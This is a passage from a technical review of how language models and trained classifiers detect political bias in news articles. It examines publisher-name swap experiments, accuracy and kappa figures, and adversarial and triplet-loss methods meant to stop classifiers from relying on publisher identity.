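| Left-leaning publishers | 15% | 10% | 45% |
| Right-leaning publishers | 65% | 40% | 85% |

Changing a left-leaning name to a right-leaning one adds 35 points for the articles in the top row and 45 for those in the bottom row, or 40 on average. Changing the articles adds 30 points under a left-leaning name and 40 under a right-leaning one, or 35 on average. The name therefore has a slightly larger average effect than the entire text of the articles.

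Showing the real names lowers the share of left-leaning publishers' articles labelled "right" from 15% to 10%, and raises the share for right-leaning publishers from 65% to 85%. Without the swap, these changes would look like an improvement in accuracy on a test whose labels come from publisher ratings.

In a name-swap test, some labels will change even if the name has no effect. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to classify 60 news snippets twice, once with a one-sentence explanation and once with a three-point explanation, and the label changed for 8 of the 60 (13%). A name-swap test therefore needs a comparison, such as the share of labels that change when researchers reword the prompt slightly or add the name of an invented publisher.

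*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) used name swaps to study how language models choose between news articles. It tested twelve models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 Nano and smaller versions of Llama, Qwen, Phi and Mistral.

In one experiment, researchers showed a model two computer-written stories on the same topic, each labelled with a publisher's name, and asked it to choose the one with higher journalistic standards. They compared every pair of 60 publishers, most of them American. If names made no difference, each publisher would win about half of its comparisons. The publishers' shares of wins had a standard deviation of 18 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Mini, but only 4 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

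The wording of the source's name also mattered. GPT-4.1 Nano chose stories from "Associated Press Fact Check" 80% of the time, but only 53% when the prompt used the organisation's X handle instead. The model apparently did not link the handle to the organisation.

Khan and colleagues then used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides. For each event, they gave a model one article from the left, one from the centre and one from the right, and asked it to choose one to publish. When the prompt named the publishers, most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist ones, and their choices differed substantially from those they made with the names hidden. When the researchers swapped the names, the choices shifted with them, and the same right-leaning articles were chosen more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist publisher. The smaller models were much less sensitive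 to publishers' names.

The researchers also told the models not to be "swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources". This did little to reduce the preference, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. Removing the source's name is more reliable than asking a model to ignore it.

Exposure to a publisher's name does not by itself explain the models' preferences. Khan and colleagues searched ten large collections of training text for documents that contain both a publisher's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The models ranked Fox News low although it appeared in many of these documents, and ranked CNN and the BBC high although they appeared in fewer. How these documents describe a publisher may matter more than how many there are.

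However, choosing an article is different from classifying it. The prompt described a good article as "well-written, informative, and unbiased", so a model could prefer Reuters because of its reputation for accuracy and still label every article's politics correctly. Researchers could test classification with the same articles and swaps by asking for each article's political leaning instead and measuring the flip rate.

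### How accurately do prompted models classify articles?

Wang and colleagues withheld the publisher's name when they tested GPT models on the AllSides dataset, because they feared that a model would otherwise rely on what it had learned about the publisher. In *Left, Right, or Center?* (2026), Kennedy, Parker and colleagues gave nine models the titles and text of 12,000 articles from the same dataset, split equally between left, centre and right. Their prompt included a few labelled examples.

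| Model | Study | What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Wang and colleagues | Full text | 40% |
| GPT-4o | Wang and colleagues | Full text | 62% |
| GPT-4o | Wang and colleagues | Full text and a list of publishers by leaning | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Kennedy and colleagues | Title and text | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 | Kennedy and colleagues | Title and text | 47.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Kennedy and colleagues | Title and text | 47.0% |
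| Grok 4 | Kennedy and colleagues | Title and text | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Kennedy and colleagues | Title and text | 40.8% |
| Qwen 3 14B | Kennedy and colleagues | Title and text | 39.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Kennedy and colleagues | Title and text | 37.3% |
| Phi 4 mini | Kennedy and colleagues | Title and text | 35.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | Kennedy and colleagues | Title and text | 33.5% |

Random guessing on the balanced sample would score 33.3%, so Ministral 3 14B did no better than chance. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

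GPT-4o's 62% is well above the 36.75% that BERT scored on publishers missing from its training data. But GPT-4o's training data probably included plenty of text about all these publishers, so they were not new to it as they were to BERT. However, a model that recognised every publisher and answered with its rating would score about 97% on this dataset, so GPT-4o must have either failed to recognise many of them or made little use of recognising them.

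GPT-5 scored 14 points lower than the older GPT-4o. The mix of articles differed, with 28% centre in the full dataset and a third in the balanced sample, but differences of that size could change the accuracy by about five points at most. The wording of the prompt may matter more. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62% to 51% when Wang and colleagues asked it to explain its answer and then criticise it.

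Kennedy and colleagues found that the commercial models labelled too many articles "centre". They call this "center-collapse" and suggest that safety training makes models more likely to give cautious answers. That is possible, but the reference labels may also be wrong. If AllSides copied them from its publisher ratings, some of the models' "centre" answers may be correct. The two people who checked Wang and colleagues' snippets also labelled more of them "centre" than the publishers' ratings implied.

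The commercial models other than DeepSeek V3.2 also largely agreed with one another, so their disagreements with the labels are not just random errors. The models might share a bias, or they might all be correctly classifying the same articles as neutral.

Models are less accurate with less text. Wang and colleagues collected 17,166 more AllSides articles and gave the models only a summary or first paragraph of each, averaging 77 words. GPT-4o was right 45% of the time and GPT-4o mini 41%. With explanations, GPT-4o's accuracy was between 41% and 43%.

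A lack of evidence in the snippets may not explain this, because the two trained annotators who checked 60 of them matched the publisher's label 90% and 82% of the time. Only about half of GPT-4o's answers for the same snippets, which the researchers showed to 124 participants, matched the label.

Those participants became more confident after seeing GPT-4o's label and explanation, whether or not the label matched the publisher's. The odds that they would change their answer were about three times higher when the explanation had three points than when it was a single sentence. A fluent explanation can therefore make a wrong label more persuasive.

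### What happens with human labels?

For *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), three researchers labelled headlines and Facebook posts about Israel and Palestine by hand instead of using publisher-level labels. They used seven categories, including "unbiased", "biased against Israel" and "biased against Palestine". On 2,961 of these texts, GPT-5 matched the human label 55.3% of the time without being given any examples.

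With seven categories, 55.3% is better than it sounds, but some categories are much more common than others. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the people and the model use each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. GPT-5's kappa was 0.338, which implies that chance would produce about 32% agreement. The human annotators' kappa with one another was 0.65 to 0.68, so GPT-5 agreed with them much less than they agreed among themselves.

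A smaller test in the same paper shows why accuracy alone can mislead. On 877 texts, GPT-5's accuracy was 68%, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09. Chance agreement was about 65% because most of the texts were "unbiased" or "unclear".

RoBERTa, a much smaller model, reached 77.2% after training on the human labels, which gave it the advantage of learning where these annotators drew the line between biased and unbiased. Both models had difficulty with subtle bias. RoBERTa often treated a quotation as the publisher's own opinion, while GPT-5 tended to label difficult cases "unbiased".

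These results are closer to a test of reading than the AllSides results, because their labels describe individual texts. But the results concern one conflict rather than left-right bias, so they can't show how well GPT-5 would classify American political news.

### Do the errors favour one side?

GPT-4's website ratings were on average 0.08 points to the left of Media Bias/Fact Check's on the scale from −3 to +3, a difference too small to matter for most purposes.

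Loru and colleagues found a clearer difference in reliability ratings. All three of their models misrated reliable right-leaning sites as unreliable more often than reliable sites from the centre or left. *Yesterday's News* found a similar imbalance in a classifier trained on publisher ratings. But the smallest group in Loru and colleagues' comparison had only 40 sites, and the 10,000 random samples of 40 sites they drew from each group can't make up for that.

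For the leaning of articles, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, looked at errors on five topics in the AllSides dataset. They removed the centre articles but still allowed the models to answer "centre". If *R* is the number of errors towards the right and *L* the number towards the left, their measure is

(*R* − *L*) / (*R* + *L*)

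A value of 0.48 means that 74% of the errors are towards the right. These are the published values:

| Model | Elections | Race and racism | Immigration | LGBT | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.23 | −0.52 | 0.03 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.20 | −0.49 | 0.05 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.15 | −0.61 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | −0.09 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

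The signs in the table may be reversed. The paper also reports that GPT-4o mini recognised left-wing articles better than right-wing ones. Most of its errors should then be right-wing articles classified too far to the left, unless the left-wing articles greatly outnumbered the right-wing ones. Yet four of its five values are positive. The paper reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash missed left-wing articles the most, but four of its values are negative. Reversing all the signs would make the table fit both descriptions.

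The paper's definition of the errors is also confusing. It counts centre articles labelled "right" as errors towards the right, although the researchers had removed the centre articles. It does not mention left-wing articles labelled "centre".

Regardless of the signs, the value for every model is lower on race than on elections, by between 0.57 and 0.76. Four models from different companies are unlikely to change their politics in the same way between two topics, so a difference in the articles is a more likely explanation. The measure counts errors instead of calculating a rate for each side, so a topic with more left-wing articles will produce more errors on left-wing articles even if a model treats both sides equally. One side may also have published more neutral reports on one of the topics.

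Researchers also disagree about what such errors reveal. Zhang and colleagues infer that Gemini 2.5 Flash is closer to the right because it recognises right-wing articles well and often labels left-wing ones "centre". But a left-leaning reader might also call a left-wing article "centre". AllSides warns of this mistake when only liberals rate a left-wing publisher. Kennedy and colleagues say Llama 3.1 8B has a left-wing bias, although they report that its ratings were too far to the right. Their interpretation makes sense only if a left-wing rater sees other people's views as more right-wing than they are.

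Kennedy and colleagues found another difference between left and right when they asked models to write summaries from a particular political perspective and had Gemini 3 Pro judge the leaning of each one. Gemini 3 Pro labelled 89% of GPT-5's left-wing summaries "left", but only 61% of its right-wing ones "right". The figures were 85% and 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 95% and 83% for Grok 4. Because there was only one judge, these results cannot show whether the models write weaker right-wing summaries or Gemini 3 Pro is worse at recognising right-wing writing.

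### Why is hiding the name not enough?

Removing the publisher's name from the prompt leaves its house style in the article. A model trained on thousands of *Politico* articles may identify the publisher from its newsletter notice as easily as from its name.

This may have happened with Wang and colleagues' best prompt, which listed 66 publishers by leaning but did not name the article's publisher. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 62% to 68%. GPT-4o may sometimes have worked out the publisher from the text and then used the list, or the list may simply have made the meaning of the three labels clearer. Wang and colleagues also describe this prompt as including the articles' source names, which would explain the gain more directly, but they write elsewhere that they never provided the source.

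Their prompt for longer explanations also encouraged GPT-4o to guess the publisher. It suggested "the typical political bias of the publication" as an indicator, which the model could use only by working out who the publisher was, since it wasn't given the name. This prompt did not improve accuracy on the snippets, perhaps because such short texts contain few cues.

A model may also have been trained on the article itself. The articles in the AllSides dataset date from 2012 to 2020, years before the release of GPT-4o. Their original web pages show the publisher's name, and AllSides displays headlines next to the publisher's name and rating. The dataset and its labels have been public since 2020. If any of this material was in the training data, a model could identify the publisher, or even the label, from a sentence in the article.

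Downloading articles again does not ensure that they were absent from a model's training data. Khan and colleagues describe their AllSides articles as previously unseen because they downloaded a new set. But AllSides published only about 480 roundups a year between 2012 and 2024, judging by Wang and colleagues' collection, so a set of 3,855 events must go back about eight years. Most of the articles were probably online before the models' training data ended, between December 2023 and January 2025. The researchers have released their collection program, which others can use to gather only articles newer than a particular model.

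Comparing a model's accuracy on articles from before and after the end of its training data would help to measure memorisation. The two groups should have the same mix of publishers, topics and lengths, because differences in any of these could also affect accuracy. New events may be harder to classify for other reasons, so lower accuracy on the newer articles would not prove that the model had memorised the older ones. But if accuracy was the same for both groups, memorisation would be unlikely to explain much of it.

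A model may recognise a publisher's style even in a new article. Researchers can test for this by asking the model to name the publisher from the text, then comparing its classification accuracy when it names the publisher correctly and when it doesn't. For example, a model might correctly name the publisher of 40% of articles, and classify 75% of those correctly but only 53% of the rest, for an overall accuracy of 62%. This would suggest that recognising the publisher helps, although those articles might also have more obvious politics.

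Inserting cues would give stronger evidence. Chun and colleagues added one publisher's newsletter notice to another publisher's article. This method needs no access to the model's internals, so it would work as well on GPT-5 as on BERT. Researchers could leave the publisher's name out of the prompt, add the notice and compare the flip rate with the rate when they add a neutral sentence instead.

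## Can training make a classifier ignore the publisher?

Training normally rewards a political news classifier for recognising publishers, since the publisher's rating matches almost every label. Researchers have tried to change this by penalising classifiers for keeping information about the publisher, training them on sets of articles in which the publisher is a misleading clue, and hiding sentences that reveal the publisher. Some of these methods raise scores on new publishers. But when the labels come from publisher ratings, a classifier can't lose all its information about publishers and still predict the labels.

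### Adversarial adaptation

Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues developed this method for images, to adapt a program trained on one kind of image to another kind that had no labels. Baly and colleagues applied it to news by adding a second classifier that tries to name the publisher. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The encoder turns an article into a vector.
2. One classifier predicts the leaning from that vector, and the other predicts the publisher from the same vector.
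3. The program calculates a loss for each classifier. The less probability a classifier gave to the right answer, the larger its loss.
4. The program adjusts each classifier to reduce its own loss.
5. The program adjusts the encoder to reduce the leaning loss and increase the publisher loss.

For the encoder, the quantity to minimise is

Σ *L*(leaning) − *λ* Σ *L*(publisher)

summed over the training articles. The number *λ* controls how heavily the publisher counts. The publisher classifier is the "adversary": it keeps looking for traces of the publisher, and the encoder keeps removing the ones it finds.

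Programmers implement the fifth step by putting a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the publisher classifier. The layer passes the vector on unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −*λ* on the way back to the encoder.

Suppose one number in the encoder helps to detect a newsletter notice. Increasing it slightly would reduce the leaning loss by 2 units and the publisher loss by 4. Ordinary training would increase it. With *λ* at 0.7, the increase would change the total by −2 + 0.7 × 4 = +0.8, so the program would reduce the number instead. With *λ* at 0.3, the change would be −2 + 0.3 × 4 = −0.8, and the program would still increase it. Baly and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 and got the best results with 0.7.

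### Triplet loss

Their other method trains the encoder on three articles at a time, all on the same topic. The first is the anchor. The "positive" article has the same leaning as the anchor but a different publisher, and the "negative" article has a different leaning but the same publisher. If *a*, *p* and *n* are the vectors of the three articles and *D* is the distance between two vectors, the loss is

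max(*D*(*a*, *p*) − *D*(*a*, *n*) + *ε*, 0)

The margin *ε* is the amount by which the positive article must be closer to the anchor than the negative one is.

An encoder that relies on house style puts the anchor close to the negative article, because the two articles share a publisher. With distances of 5 to the positive article and 3 to the negative one, and a margin of 1, the loss is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3. If training changes the distances to 2 and 4, the loss falls to zero. Baly and colleagues then trained the encoder and a classifier on the leaning labels. This second stage does not penalise recognising publishers, so the encoder could relearn some publisher cues.

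The training used 35,017 triplets, which is surprising because suitable negative articles are scarce. If two articles from one publisher have different labels, at least one label must differ from the publisher's. Only 1,080 articles in the whole dataset have such a label. If they are spread evenly, about 714 are in the training set, and each would have to appear in about 49 triplets on average.

That is possible, because a publisher with one exceptional article on immigration and 50 ordinary ones provides 50 pairs, and each pair can go with many positive articles. But the 35,017 triplets would then contain much less information than the same number of independent ones. Baly and colleagues may also have relaxed the rule for negative articles, but they don't explain how they found enough.

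The exceptions may not be about politics either. If they are left over from old ratings, the triplets train the encoder to separate old articles from new ones, and if they are by separately rated columnists, to separate columns from news. In either case, most of the benefit probably comes from the positive articles, which draw together different publishers with the same leaning. Researchers could check this by taking the negative articles from other publishers and seeing whether the method works just as well.

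### Do these methods help on new publishers?

Baly and colleagues tested both methods on the 1,200 articles from 12 publishers that were missing from the training data.

| Encoder | Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Mean absolute error | Reversals, share of all articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | None | 32.30% | 31.51 | 0.97 | 29% |
| LSTM | Adversarial adaptation | 40.57% | 40.33 | 0.69 | 10% |
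| LSTM | Triplet loss | 46.42% | 45.44 | 0.62 | 8% |
| BERT | None | 36.75% | 35.53 | 0.90 | 27% |
| BERT | Adversarial adaptation | 46.22% | 43.87 | 0.59 | 5% |
| BERT | Triplet loss | 51.41% | 48.26 | 0.51 | 2% |

The last column, the share of reversals, is calculated from the others. It equals the mean absolute error minus the share of wrong answers, because a reversal counts double in the mean absolute error.

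BERT's accuracy rose by 9.5 points with adversarial adaptation and by 14.7 with triplet loss. More strikingly, triplet loss almost eliminated reversals. Without either method, BERT confused left with right about as often as random guessing would. The error figures in this table could contain mistakes, however, because another table in the paper gives a mean absolute error of 0.32 alongside an accuracy of 49.75%, which is impossible.

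Part of the improvement probably comes from predicting "centre" more often. The test set appears to have 300 centre articles. With triplet loss, BERT made about 550 mistakes between neighbouring classes, so even if it got every centre article wrong, it must have labelled at least 250 left or right articles "centre". These are smaller mistakes than confusing left with right, but a reader using the classifier to find conservative articles would miss many of them.

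The gains in accuracy are also less certain than they look, because each publisher makes up 8.3% of the test set. BERT could gain 9.5 points by correctly classifying the articles of little more than one additional publisher, and 14.7 points by doing so for two. Both methods helped both encoders, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but all the results come from the same 12 publishers.

### Choosing which sentences to read

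Chun and colleagues suspected that adversarial adaptation alone would not stop a classifier from using publisher cues. Their model, RatAA, combines it with a program that selects sentences:

1. The selector gives every sentence two scores, one for how much it should help to predict the leaning and one for how much it should help to predict the publisher.
2. The leaning classifier receives only the 40% of sentences with the highest leaning scores.
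3. The publisher classifier receives the article without the 40% of sentences that have the highest publisher scores. With the obvious cues hidden, it has to find weaker ones.
4. The reversed gradient from the publisher classifier lowers the leaning scores of sentences that reveal the publisher.

A second version adds another penalty. If the publisher classifier assigns at least 80% probability to a publisher based on the sentences chosen for the leaning classifier, the program trains the leaning classifier to give all three leanings equal probability for that article.

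The table compares these models with HAN, the ordinary network on which RatAA builds. The flip rates are again averages over nine publishers.

| Model | Accuracy on leaning | Flip rate, whole-sentence and template cues | Flip rate, partial cues | Flip rate, all cues | Accuracy on publisher (probe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | 83% | 27% | 43% | 35% | 60% |
| Adversarial adaptation alone | 62.7% | 27% | 44% | 36% | not reported |
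| RatAA | 67.6% | 4% | 15% | 10% | 45% |
| RatAA with the further penalty | 63% | 4% | 17% | 11% | 40% |

Chun and colleagues write that the model with adversarial adaptation alone no longer relies on publisher information, except for cues from centre publishers. But its average flip rate is no lower than HAN's, and it lost 20 points of accuracy. Cues from left-leaning publishers flipped fewer predictions (17%, down from 29%), cues from centre publishers flipped more (59%, up from 45%), and cues from right-leaning publishers flipped about as many as before.

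RatAA's flip rates are much lower than HAN's, but it also ignores 60% of each article. If it chose sentences at random, it would miss the inserted cue 60% of the time, and that alone would reduce HAN's flip rates to about 11% for whole-sentence and template cues and 17% for partial ones. RatAA's rate is clearly lower than this for newsletter notices and similar sentences, at 4%, but for partial cues, at 15%, it is barely lower than a random choice of sentences might produce. A fair comparison would be a version of HAN that uses a random 40% of each article.

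Chun and colleagues also left out the most important test, which is how the classifier performs on new publishers. They split the data randomly, so the publishers in the test set also appeared in training. On familiar publishers, a classifier that stops recognising the publisher should lose accuracy even if it gets better at identifying political leaning. The drop from about 80% to between 62.7% and 67.6% therefore shows how much accuracy the method loses on familiar publishers, but the paper does not show that it improves accuracy on new ones. Chun and colleagues acknowledge that some publisher cues also contain political information, and their model is trained to ignore those cues too.

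### Why can't a classifier forget the publisher completely?

Suppose every article is labelled with its publisher's political leaning. If we can infer from an article's vector that it leans left, we can also infer that it does not come from Fox News. A vector with no information about the publisher therefore has none about the leaning.

In the AllSides dataset, 3.11% of the labels differ from the publisher's, which leaves a little room. Write *Y* for the leaning, *P* for the publisher and *Z* for the vector. *H* measures uncertainty in bits, and *I* measures how many bits one thing reveals about another. Then

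*I*(*Z*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*Z*; *P*) + *I*(*Z*; *Y* | *P*) ≤ *I*(*Z*; *P*) + *H*(*Y* | *P*)

If the vector reveals nothing about the publisher, *I*(*Z*; *P*) is zero. What it reveals about the leaning then can't exceed *H*(*Y* | *P*), the uncertainty about the leaning that remains when we know the publisher. Fano's inequality limits this uncertainty when we know how often a guess is wrong. Guessing the publisher's label is wrong 3.11% of the time, and there are two other labels to choose from, so

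*H*(*Y* | *P*) ≤ −0.0311 log₂ 0.0311 − 0.9689 log₂ 0.9689 + 0.0311 log₂ 2 ≈ 0.23 bits

Given the shares of left, centre and right articles, the uncertainty about an article's leaning is 1.58 bits. A vector without publisher information can therefore contain at most about 15% of the information needed to predict the labels. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves more generally that after all information about a concept is removed, what remains of the original data can't exceed the part that the concept did not determine.

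A classifier with no information about publishers gives answers unrelated to the publisher, so it can match publishers' ratings no more often than one that always gives the same answer. Always answering "right" matches about 37% of the labels. The exceptions can add only about three points, which limits accuracy to roughly 40%.

A slightly larger share of Chun and colleagues' articles are right-leaning, which raises the maximum to about 43%. Their adversarially trained models scored between 62.7% and 67.6%, so they must still have information about the publisher. The probe results fit this conclusion.

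*On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning* (2021) describes a general trade-off between predicting one attribute accurately and ignoring another, which arises whenever the two are statistically related. In some datasets the relation is weak, or comes from how a particular model represents the text. When labels are copied from publishers, the relation is built into the dataset, so a better model can't remove it.

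### What if it forgets only part?

A more sensible aim is to remove the information that separates publishers with the same leaning. The vector could still reveal that an article comes from a left-leaning publisher, but not whether that publisher is the *New York Times* or *Vox*. Identifying one of 73 publishers takes at most 6.2 bits. The leaning accounts for 1.58 of these, so the encoder could discard up to 4.6 bits about the publisher without losing information needed to predict the labels.

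One way to remove information about the publisher while keeping the political leaning is to train a separate publisher classifier for each leaning. The classifier for left-leaning articles then learns only to tell left-leaning publishers apart, so training does not reward the encoder for removing information about leaning.

In theory, ordinary adversarial adaptation does the same if *λ* is below 1. Suppose all the labels match their publishers' and both classifiers are as good as they can be. Their average losses then equal the uncertainty that remains once we know the vector, and the quantity to minimise becomes

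*H*(*Y* | *Z*) − *λH*(*P* | *Z*) = (1 − *λ*) *H*(*Y* | *Z*) − *λH*(*P* | *Y*, *Z*)

The first term on the right is the remaining uncertainty about the leaning, and the second is the remaining uncertainty about the publisher among those with that leaning. The best encoder removes everything about the publisher except the leaning when *λ* is below 1, and removes the leaning too when *λ* is above 1. Baly and colleagues used 0.7 and Chun and colleagues used 0.8, both in the range where the best encoder keeps the leaning. Real classifiers are never perfect, so the change would be more gradual in practice and might occur at a different value.

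Some of RatAA's 45% on the publisher probe is unavoidable, since knowing an article's leaning is enough to name the right publisher up to 31% of the time. A better test would be to train a separate probe for each leaning and compare its accuracy with that of always naming the largest publisher in that group.

A classifier could pass that test perfectly without using the political content of the articles. Its encoder could recognise *Politico* from its newsletter notice and *Vox* from its punctuation, then give both the same vector, meaning "left". Nothing in the vector would distinguish the two publishers, and the classifier would label nearly every article from familiar publishers correctly. It would fail on a new publisher with a different notice.

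Removal within each leaning also can't eliminate cues that many publishers on one side share, such as a common website template, because these cues don't help to tell those publishers apart. It doesn't change the labels either, so a neutral report from Fox News is still labelled "right".

### Does the adversary find everything?

In some tasks, removing unwanted information should not reduce a classifier's accuracy, because the information is unrelated to the label. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested adversarial training on such a task. An LSTM learned to predict whether a tweet had a positive or negative emoji, while an adversary tried to predict whether it was written in African-American or Standard American English, which the researchers used as a proxy for the writer's race. They balanced the data so that guessing would be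 right half the time on both questions.

After 50 rounds of training, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, which suggested that the encoder's vectors no longer held the information it was trained to detect. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on its vectors. The new classifier was right 56.0% of the time, and 59.7% of the time on tweets that had not been used in the adversarial training. Without an adversary, the figure was 64.5%, so adversarial training had removed only some of the information.

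Stronger adversaries did not solve the problem. Using five at once reduced the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could no longer learn the main task. Setting *λ* to 5 also left accuracy on the emoji task at 50%. The new classifiers did best on tweets with rare words. Elazar and Goldberg suggest that these words appeared too few times in training for the encoder to learn to hide them. A news classifier might fail to hide a columnist's favourite phrase for the same reason.

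The results were worse when the unwanted information helped to predict the label. The researchers changed the mix so that 80% of the tweets in one emoji class used one dialect and 80% of those in the other class used the other dialect. The new classifier then identified the dialect correctly 60.6% of the time, despite the adversary. Larger adversaries raised this to between 63.8% and 69.4%. In the AllSides dataset, publisher and label are much more closely linked than dialect and emoji class were in this experiment.

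Newer methods had similar trouble. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested five earlier methods, one of them adversarial, on three datasets of tweets and biographies. With versions of BERT trained for the main task, flexible classifiers could still recover the author's dialect or gender at least 12 to 14 percentage points more often than chance, even after the most effective method was applied. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls removing information so that such classifiers cannot recover it largely an open problem, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) repeats the warning that beating an adversary does not guarantee the information is gone.

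Akbari and colleagues did better with their own method, Obliviator. It reduces a general measure of statistical dependence step by step, so it does not depend on what one adversary can detect. It brought recovery of the unwanted information close to chance on all three datasets, often with little loss on the main task. The loss grew as the link between the unwanted information and the label got stronger.

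With news, the more thoroughly a method removes information, the more it matters which information researchers choose to remove. If Obliviator removed all publisher information from AllSides articles, accuracy would fall to about 40% at best, so researchers would need to apply it within each leaning instead.

### Reading the structure of an article

Another approach is to give the classifier something better to learn from than individual words, such as the structure of an article's argument. In *Predicting Political Orientation in News with Latent Discourse Structure*, Devatine, Muller and Braud (2022) used a program to split each article into short units of argument, averaging about 19 words. Their network then learned how the units depend on one another and arranged them in a tree. The idea is that left-wing and right-wing writers may build their arguments differently, whatever the publisher's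 house style.

Devatine and colleagues also used adversarial adaptation, with *λ* set to 0.7. They trained the adversary to predict only the ten most common publishers, which supply 74% of the training articles. Baly and colleagues had got better results from triplet loss, but Devatine and colleagues found adversarial adaptation more promising.

The full model classified 54.39% of articles correctly when their publishers were missing from the training data. Its accuracy fell to 48.76% when it used whole sentences as its units, and to 46.97% without the tree. Giving the full model only the first 512 tokens of each article lowered its accuracy to 50.04%.

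The paper doesn't report accuracy without the adversary, so it doesn't show how much the adversary helped. In an analysis of which words influenced the predictions, publishers' names had less influence with the adversary but still had some. The analysis also shows that some names were still in the articles after Baly and colleagues tried to remove them.

Devatine and colleagues' model scored 54.39%, three points above the 51.41% that BERT reached with triplet loss, but the test sets differ. Devatine and colleagues used the released files, in which 46% of the test articles have the most common label, so their model scored eight points higher than a program that always gives that label. On its own test set, BERT with triplet loss scored ten points higher than a program that always gives the most common label there.

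The new model also labelled articles "centre" far too often. It correctly identified 73% of the centre articles and 62% of the right-leaning ones, but only 27% of the left-leaning ones. Based on the reported precision, it seems to have labelled about 42% of the articles "centre", when only 23% were.

A follow-up makes the benefit of the adversary look smaller still. Devatine, Muller and Braud (2023), in *An Integrated Approach for Political Bias Prediction and Explanation*, tested several models on the same new publishers:

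| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa, reading the whole article in overlapping pieces | 52.63% |
| Argument structure with adversarial adaptation | 54.39% |
| Longformer, which reads up to 4,096 tokens at once | 56.11% |
| POLITICS, a version of RoBERTa with extra training on 3.6 million news articles | 60.44% |

Only the model with argument structure was trained with an adversary, and two of the models without one scored higher. Even plain RoBERTa came within two points of the model with the adversary. Each result comes from a single training run, so a gap that small means little. The extra training of POLITICS may also have included articles from some of the test publishers, in which case those publishers weren't entirely new to it.

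Hong and colleagues also relied on structure, but did not penalise their model for recognising publishers. The model turns each sentence into a vector and adds information about its position in the article. It then compares every sentence with the headline to estimate which sentences make the main points and which support them. It does this several times in parallel, predicts a leaning each time and averages the predictions.

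Their model's average macro-F1 was about six points higher than BERT's on one set of new publishers (47.5 compared with 41.7), but only about one point higher on the other (52.5 compared with 51.3).

Hong and colleagues see the smaller gap between the two sets as evidence that their model depends less on each publisher's writing style. They may be right, but the gap could also be smaller because their model processes whole articles, while their BERT processes only the first 512 tokens. Chun and colleagues' probe results also suggest that sentence vectors can preserve a publisher's style. Inserting publisher cues into the test articles would test more directly whether the model depends on publisher style.

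The advantage also depends on having enough training data. With only 1,000 training articles, Hong and colleagues' model still beat BERT on the first set of publishers (42.3 to 36.3) but lost on the second (39.7 to 46.4).

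## Do better training data or outside knowledge help?

Penalising a classifier for recognising publishers does not change the articles and labels it learns from. Researchers have tried to improve these by cleaning the text, comparing reports on the same story, mixing many datasets and replacing the labels. Others have instead given the classifier extra information about the publisher.

### Can cleaning hide the publisher?

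Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *POLITICS*, collected 3.7 million political articles from 11 American publishers and cleaned them in two steps. They masked every phrase that named the publisher, such as "NYTimes" or "nytimes.com". They also deleted any of an article's first two or last two paragraphs that contained a sentence its publisher had repeated more than 100 times, which removed most newsletter notices and notes about the author.

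It doesn't catch a notice in the middle of an article, a notice that appears only 50 times, or any habit of spelling and punctuation. In the paper's example, taken from reports on Donald Trump's Covid-19 diagnosis, the *Washington Times* writes "Mr. Trump said" and Breitbart writes "Trump said". No rule about names or notices would remove the "Mr."

Russian newspapers have similar habits. *Identifying Partisan Slant in News Articles and Twitter during Political Crises* (2017) reports that *Kommersant* stands out for using *gospodin*, a title much like "Mr.", and the word for "more details".

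Verma found that cleaning the ISOT fake-news dataset had little effect. Removing duplicates and the tag that identifies Reuters lowered a simple classifier's F1 by only 1.21 points. Switching among nine ways of turning the text into numbers, with vocabularies that differed 35-fold in size, also made almost no difference. The remaining signal seems to be spread over many ordinary words, so deleting a short list of them would not remove it. Cleaning is still worth doing, because it takes little effort and newsletter notices flipped many predictions in tests by Chun and colleagues.

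### Comparing reports on the same story

Liu and colleagues also grouped their articles by story. Their program matched articles that appeared within three days of each other and had similar words and names, which produced about a million groups with an average of 4.3 articles each. They used these groups to give RoBERTa extra training with two triplet losses. In both, the anchor is a left or right article, and the positive article covers the same story for another publisher on the same side. The negative article differs:

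- For the ideology loss, it covers the same story but comes from the other side.
- For the story loss, it comes from the anchor's own publisher but covers a different story.

Both losses use the same formula as the triplet loss of Baly and colleagues, with a margin of 0.5 for ideology and 1.0 for story. The full objective is

0.25 × ideology loss + 0.25 × story loss + 0.5 × word loss

The word loss measures the program's errors in filling in hidden words. It hides names and emotional words more often than others, because a writer's choice of them often reveals a political view.

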